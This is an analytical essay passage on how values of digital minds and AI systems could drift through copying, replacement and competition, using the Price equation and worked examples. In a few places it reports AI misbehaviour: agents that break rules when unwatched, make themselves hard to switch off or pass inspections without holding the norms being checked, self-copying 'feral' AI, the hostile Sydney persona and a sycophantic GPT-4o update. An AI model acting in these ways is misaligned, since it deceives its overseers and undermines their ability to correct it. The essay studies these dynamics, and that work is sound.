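Holden Karnofsky writes in *Weak point in “most important century”* that conflict between societies is the most likely source of continued change. He thinks advanced technology could remove ageing, generational turnover and natural disasters as causes of change, and make populations much easier to monitor. But the technology would not obviously stop one government from attacking another. A government that controlled everything within its borders might still have to change to keep up with its rivals.

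The future could be predictable even with competition. Karnofsky expects competition to favour the most ambitious, productive and aggressive minds, which might come to fill most of the galaxy. This would add a steady pressure that the random walk lacks, and it could move a whole population in one direction for as long as the competition lasted. He also describes ways the competition might end. The first country to develop advanced AI could gain a lead equivalent to centuries of research, the great powers could divide up space by treaty, or settlements could turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. He calls his treatment of lock-in under-developed and says he is far from confident in it.

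A group could also lose power without a war or a change in its values. Robin Hanson has suggested that a world government might rot, as old firms and old software often do, when accumulated special cases make it harder to adapt. It would keep its values but gradually lose the ability to act on them. This is a reason to doubt that any group will keep roughly the same form and power for millions of years, even if its members live forever. Milder kinds of lock-in could still happen, such as a constitution that lasts far longer than any has so far. Deliberate attempts at permanence also look riskier, since a government that restricts new ideas in order to last may speed up its own decay.

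These objections are much stronger over a million years than over 50. At *s* = 1,000, 50 years contain 50,000 lived years, and institutions would have to last that long to protect people now alive. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that human decision-makers would have a selfish reason to build such institutions, since rapid upheaval would threaten their own positions too. Much of the work would be the same however long the institutions had to last, so keeping society stable for much longer than a few decades might take little extra effort. If many people expect rapid upheaval, they could therefore act to prevent it.

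Speed could also bring lock-in sooner. Karnofsky points out that an open society has repeated chances to close itself and may then stay closed, and that fast minds could live through a lot of time before this century ends. Suppose an open society has a 0.1% chance of locking in its values in each lived year. At human speed, it has about a 7% chance of doing so within 75 calendar years. At *s* = 1,000, the chance reaches 50% in about eight months, which might leave humans very little time to influence which values are locked in.

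## Copying and selection as a replacement for generations

A society's values can change even if each of its minds keeps the same values forever. This happens when the owners of the hardware run more copies of some minds and fewer of others. Copying and deletion then change how common each set of values is, as birth and death do among humans, but possibly much faster.

Shulman and Bostrom note that an owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately load a fully educated mind of the newest edition, while human parents wait nine months for a baby who can do almost nothing. They think economic pressure could lead owners to erase "obsolete" minds very often and give the same hardware to minds that earn more. Many minds in such a society would be mature in character but very young in calendar time, and few would live as long as they could.

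A group of digital minds can expand without waiting for new machines if it replaces other minds on existing ones. If 99 million of a country's 100 million digital minds support human property rights, an opponent who wanted to match them by adding minds would need hardware for another 98 million. An opponent who seized the existing machines could reach the same balance by replacing 49 million minds. Bostrom and Shulman think the possibility of replacement would make attacks more tempting. Massacring a human population destroys a country's production, whereas an attacker who replaces digital minds and leaves the hardware intact gets the production too.

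Replacement could also happen gradually, through ordinary business decisions that nobody intends as politics.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American who had taught himself population genetics, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. One comes from differences in copying, and the other from changes between a mind and its successors. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks draws on it in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) because it contains no reference to genes or biology. Over one replacement cycle, the calendar time in which the minds on a stock of hardware give way to others, it reads

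*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

- *z* describes a mind's values. Here it is 1 if the mind holds a certain protective norm and 0 if it does not. The average, *z̄*, is then the share of minds that hold the norm, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that share over the cycle.
- *w* is the number of successors a mind has at the end of the cycle, counting the mind itself if it is still running. A mind that the owner deletes without copying has *w* = 0. The average, *w̄*, is 1 if the population stays the same size.
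- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of copying and values: the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two averages. It is negative if minds that hold the norm leave fewer successors than minds that don't.
- Δ*z* is the difference between a mind's values and the average values of its successors. E(*w* Δ*z*) averages this over all minds, counting each in proportion to its successors. Persuasion, retraining and deliberate editing all enter here.

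Changes that minds make to their own values appear in E(*w* Δ*z*). If every successor has exactly its predecessor's values, this term is zero, but the population's average value still changes as long as the covariance isn't zero.

The equation is true of any population by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone supplies the copying rates.

### A norm that loses by one percent

Suppose that 99% of minds hold a norm against taking human property and that successors inherit values perfectly. Norm holders leave an average of one successor each per cycle, while the others leave 1.01, perhaps because they accept profitable deals that norm holders refuse. The covariance between holding the norm and number of successors is then 0.99 × 0.01 × (−0.01), or about −0.0001. The share of minds holding the norm falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point in the first cycle.

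At the start, 99 minds hold the norm for every one that doesn't, and each cycle divides that ratio by 1.01. The two groups are equal in size after *n* cycles, when 1.01^*n* = 99, which gives *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.01, or about 462.

| Length of a cycle | Support falls to 90% (241 cycles) | Support falls to 50% (462 cycles) | Support falls to 10% (683 cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years, roughly a human generation | 6,000 years | 11,500 years | 17,000 years |
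| 1 year | 241 years | 462 years | 683 years |
| 1 month | 20 years | 38 years | 57 years |
| 1 week | 4.6 years | 9 years | 13 years |
| 1 day | 8 months | 15 months | 22 months |

A norm's 1% disadvantage would hardly matter to anyone now alive if replacement took a human generation, but if it happened monthly, a thirty-year-old would probably live to see the norm lose its majority.

The decline would be easy to miss because support stays above 90% for more than half of the time it takes to reach parity. At parity, the norm loses about a quarter of a percentage point of support per cycle, 25 times as much as at the start. By then, its supporters no longer have the two-thirds majority that many constitutions require for an amendment.

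The result also depends on the size of the advantage. With a 0.1% advantage, support would take about 4,600 cycles to fall to half, or 383 years at one cycle a month. With a 10% advantage, it would take 49 cycles, or about four years.

In this calculation, how quickly the norm disappears depends on how often owners replace the minds, not on the speed-up factor *s*. With weekly replacement, even minds running at human speed would lose the norm in nine years. If owners replaced them every 25 years, the norm would last for millennia, even in minds running a thousand times faster.

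Thinking speed could still affect the length of the cycle. If owners replaced emulations after about a century of lived time, when Robin Hanson expects them to become too inflexible to work, the norm would reach parity in 46 calendar years at *s* = 1,000 and in 46,000 at human speed. Selection would then speed up in proportion to thinking, as proportional scaling assumes. Owners would also have more work to evaluate when they choose among emulations, since a week at *s* = 1,000 contains 19 lived years.

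Shorter cycles speed up selection only if owners make a fresh choice at each replacement, with the same bias each time. If minds without the norm spread instead because their extra profit pays for 1% more copies per calendar year, weekly replacement only spreads that 1% over 52 replacements, and parity still takes about 462 years. The table therefore applies best where owners rely on something they can measure anew each time, such as a test score or the last job's results.

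### When selection fails

Hendrycks uses the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and different variants must propagate at different rates. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will easily meet all three, but any one of these conditions can fail for values in particular.

If all minds are exact copies with the same values, the covariance is zero and there is nothing to select. Hendrycks expects plenty of variation because users want different things. One company might instruct its AI agents not to break the law, and a less responsible one might instruct them not to get caught. Copies of a single mind could also develop different values through different experiences. Random copying errors are a less likely source of variation, since error correction can make them very rare.

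Inheritance fails if a mind's successors don't keep its values. Hendrycks considers inheritance almost automatic, because even developers who train a system from scratch reuse architectures and data that worked before. But two systems can share an architecture and differ completely on what humans are owed. Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that developers borrow improvements from one another and sometimes redesign whole systems, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens selection. A company could copy the programming skill of a rival's system without copying its politics.

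In the worked example, inspectors could stop the decline by restoring the norm in just 1% of the minds that lacked it at each replacement cycle, which would cancel the 1% copying advantage. They would need to recognise those minds, though, and inspections favour minds that pass them, whether or not those minds hold the norm. Hendrycks similarly argues that a system that only appears useful to its owner may spread as well as one that is useful.

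Finally, copying may have nothing to do with values, or may favour the protective ones. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders who control reproduction have produced many meek and obedient dogs, although the process meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Developers today likewise choose which AI systems to copy, and they have reasons to drop those that deceive or disobey them. In a less comfortable example from Bostrom and Shulman, an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass because employers want compliant workers.

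Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems would not necessarily be safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies would select AI systems for lethality. A digital mind loyal to its owner could also be dangerous to humans who own no hardware, because it might favour cutting the payments they live on.

An accidental link between values and copying is enough to shift a population's values. If the best accountant among the emulations happened to oppose those payments, firms that copied it for its accounting would copy its politics too. Such accidents would mostly cancel out among millions of different minds, but among a few hundred they could move the average a long way in a single cycle.

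### Copying that keeps values the same

Shulman's paper on emulations describes a "superorganism", a group of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. Such a group would replace each worker with a fresh copy before the worker's views could drift. Some members might accept deletion because they regard a recent copy of themselves as a continuation of their own life, and others for the reasons a soldier might die for a country.

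Superorganisms would be very productive. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, load a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards, so that no copy worked tired. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour. The owner could also test a saved mind's loyalties in staged situations before making any copies for real work. All the copies would start with the values that passed, and none would run long enough to acquire new ones. Both terms of the Price equation would therefore be close to zero within the group.

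Selection could still act between superorganisms. Shulman expects that when wages are near subsistence, even a modestly more productive lineage could outbid the others for the machines they need to exist. In his account, a superorganism might gain such an advantage by trying different educational methods on thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, using the best performers to build the next template, and deleting the rest. This is selective breeding, and values could change with each new template. Shulman warns that competition could force groups to adopt alterations that raise productivity but risk insanity or a change of values.

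Resetting minds to a saved state protects a norm only as long as the owner can afford to keep using the old state. Laws could reduce the pressure to alter minds within one country, but a country that banned profitable alterations might fall behind those that didn't. Shulman proposes a global authority to control this competition. Superorganisms could help build it, because rival governments could staff joint inspection teams with copies that each government had tested, and reset the copies regularly so they couldn't carry secrets home.

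Hanson's emulation society has a weaker version of this stability. He expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand humans, and he calls all the copies of one person a clan. Members of a clan would start with the same habits and convictions, so there would be few distinct sets of values to choose between. According to the *Variations* chapter, the top few clans slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital through improvements to their minds, employers learning which clans suit which jobs, and random drift in wealth.

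In Hanson's scenario, values might change the most at the beginning, when employers choose fewer than a thousand people out of billions to copy, based on productivity. If hard-working people who are comfortable with being copied differ politically from everyone else, the new society would differ from the old one before its first replacement cycle ended. The slow concentration of jobs that follows could also matter to humans. A clan that opposed human property rights might be harmless with 0.1% of the jobs but not with 20%.

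Shulman and Bostrom propose using copying to create a supermajority of digital minds that have very good lives and want to preserve the norms that protect humans and animals. The supermajority would also uphold those norms when later generations are designed. This is essential, because the norm in the worked example started with 99% support and still lost. A supermajority has to control who gets copied, for instance with a charge on new copies that cancels the 1% advantage. With monthly cycles, its members would have about twenty years to act before their support fell below 90%, provided they tracked the slow decline.

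Shulman and Bostrom also discuss rules that could stop rivals from manufacturing opponents. Anyone who wanted to create minds might need a permit, or have to share their vote with the copies they made. They are less sure about the ethics of the supermajority itself. Designing minds to consent to an arrangement is a much more exact form of control than passing norms on to children through upbringing, and it may be wrong even if everyone involved is happy with the result.

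### Selection against what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom gave an early and gloomy account of unregulated competition. He imagined uploaded minds that outcompete others by handing over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, until nobody conscious remains. He also considered a milder case in which minds that spend resources on play, humour or friendship lose out to minds that only work. Either outcome could arise without anyone wanting it, as long as each step benefits whoever takes it. His remedy, like Shulman's, was a single authority able to steer the competition.

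Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to AI systems of any kind. An agent willing to break a rule when nobody is looking has all the options of a scrupulous agent and some extra ones, so it should do slightly better, and firms that use such agents should outgrow the rest. Agents that make themselves hard to switch off should also last longer than those that don't. He argues that evolution depends on the number of generations, and that several AI generations could pass within minutes.

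At one generation a minute, the norm in the worked example would reach parity in under eight hours. But such short generations can speed up selection only for traits that affect a mind's success over very short periods, and it is hard to see how a mind's attitude to human pensions could affect its success within a minute. An unscrupulous trading program might outperform an honest one in that time, but the benefits of cutting pensions would take months or years to show up in anyone's accounts.

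In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), an economist on the blog Marginal Revolution complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions without a formal model, although evolutionary biology has many. The Price equation partly fills this gap. It shows that the conclusion depends on a negative covariance between protective values and copying, which Hendrycks has to argue for separately. His three conditions don't establish it, because they also hold for domesticated animals such as spaniels.

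Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection. They also doubt that fierce competition between companies has to produce selfish machines. They point out that airlines have competed for decades while flying has become much safer, since crashes drive passengers away. But those passengers are customers, and humans who depended on transfers from a digital economy might buy very little, so companies would have no commercial reason to select minds that cared about them.

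They do accept his conclusion for AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. This may be harder to avoid among digital minds with rights, since an emulation could own its hardware and decide when to copy itself. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind competition. But individual planning wouldn't be enough if systems that planned only to multiply left more copies than those with other goals.

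### Ideas that spread from mind to mind

Ideas can also spread by copying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) treats beliefs, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now all of them have needed human hosts, which has put a rough limit on the damage they could do, because a belief that ruined every community that held it tended to disappear with those communities.

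Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could weaken this limit by creating, choosing and passing on culture themselves. Ideas that are easy for AI systems to understand and pass on would gain an advantage whether or not they were good for people. An ideology hostile to humans could persist without human followers.

They also expect cultural evolution to speed up. AI systems could generate and test huge numbers of messages, finding more addictive content and more extreme political stories. Old compromises between competing interests might break down before new ones formed. Societies would have less time to develop cultural "antibodies", such as people's learned wariness of spam.

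For an idea, the equivalent of a generation is the time between hearing it and passing it on. Suppose a claim has a 1% advantage over its rival each time minds retell them, and they do so once per lived day. Its share of the population would grow from 1% to half in 462 lived days, which is 15 months for humans but 11 hours at *s* = 1,000. Change would then speed up in full proportion to thinking, with no need for new hardware or deletion.

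That calculation assumes that minds keep switching between claims as easily as people switch between jokes, which settled adults don't do with their moral views. Fast minds might therefore exchange slogans very quickly while their basic commitments stayed the same, unless owners kept loading copies of minds saved at an impressionable age. Human audiences would slow the process further, because people have to read a message at human speed before anyone can know whether it worked on them. AI systems could avoid part of that delay by testing messages on simulated readers.

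One of Kulveit and colleagues' examples has already happened on a small scale. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved as a volatile and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1. The character had spread without anyone copying the original program. Developers now usually adjust their products to suppress it, much as breeders select against an unwanted trait. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm so far has been small.

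### What today's models can show

*Darwin's LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that natural selection is already shaping AI models, whatever their developers intend. Companies copy current models in vast numbers and replace them often. The models are otherwise a poor stand-in for a society of digital minds, since they hold no offices and it is unclear whether they have values or only express them.

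AI models are currently replaced after anywhere from a few months to about two years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026. GPT-4.5 lasted less than five months in OpenAI's service for developers. At two years per cycle, a 1% advantage would take more than nine centuries to bring a norm from 99% to 50%. But a company today usually moves most of its users to a new version within weeks, so any difference in expressed values between the versions reaches nearly everyone at once instead of spreading through small advantages.

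Those differences can be measured. In *"Turning right"?* (2025), Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu gave several versions of ChatGPT a standard political questionnaire more than 3,000 times in total. All the versions scored on the libertarian left, but newer ones were significantly further to the right than older ones. They controlled for user interaction and could not trace the shift directly to changes in the training data. Such questionnaires are a crude measure, because a model's answers can depend on the wording and may not match what it does in longer tasks.

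*Value Drifts* (2025), by Mehar Bhatia and colleagues, tracked the positions that Llama and Qwen models expressed on contested questions during the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The models mostly acquired their positions during supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers. Later training on preferences between answers rarely changed those positions much when the researchers used popular datasets.

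Ordinary use has no comparable effect because, as with the Moltbook agents, conversations don't change the underlying model. Without saved memories, a released version can answer billions of questions and still start the next conversation exactly as it started the first.

Using a model does affect its values indirectly, when developers train on data from that use. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had given millions of these ratings, but they had no effect on the model until OpenAI trained on them.

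Users can also influence replacement more directly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many people who missed the older model's warmth protested. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. The model's expressed character helped keep it running, and selection depends on this kind of link between character and copying. This was a single case, though, and OpenAI still made the decision.

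Traits can also pass between models without developers noticing. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the preference and trained a second model on the numbers, and the second model came to prefer owls as well. The preference transferred only if both models had started from the same or a very similar base model. A company that trains each version on the output of the last might therefore pass on traits without meaning to.

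For current models, then, the pace of change in expressed values depends much more on how often companies retrain and replace the models than on how many words the models process. This is some evidence against proportional scaling, but it results from developers' choice to freeze a model's parameters after training. They could instead build systems that keep learning from everything they do. Emulations would learn this way from the start, because they copy brains that keep learning.
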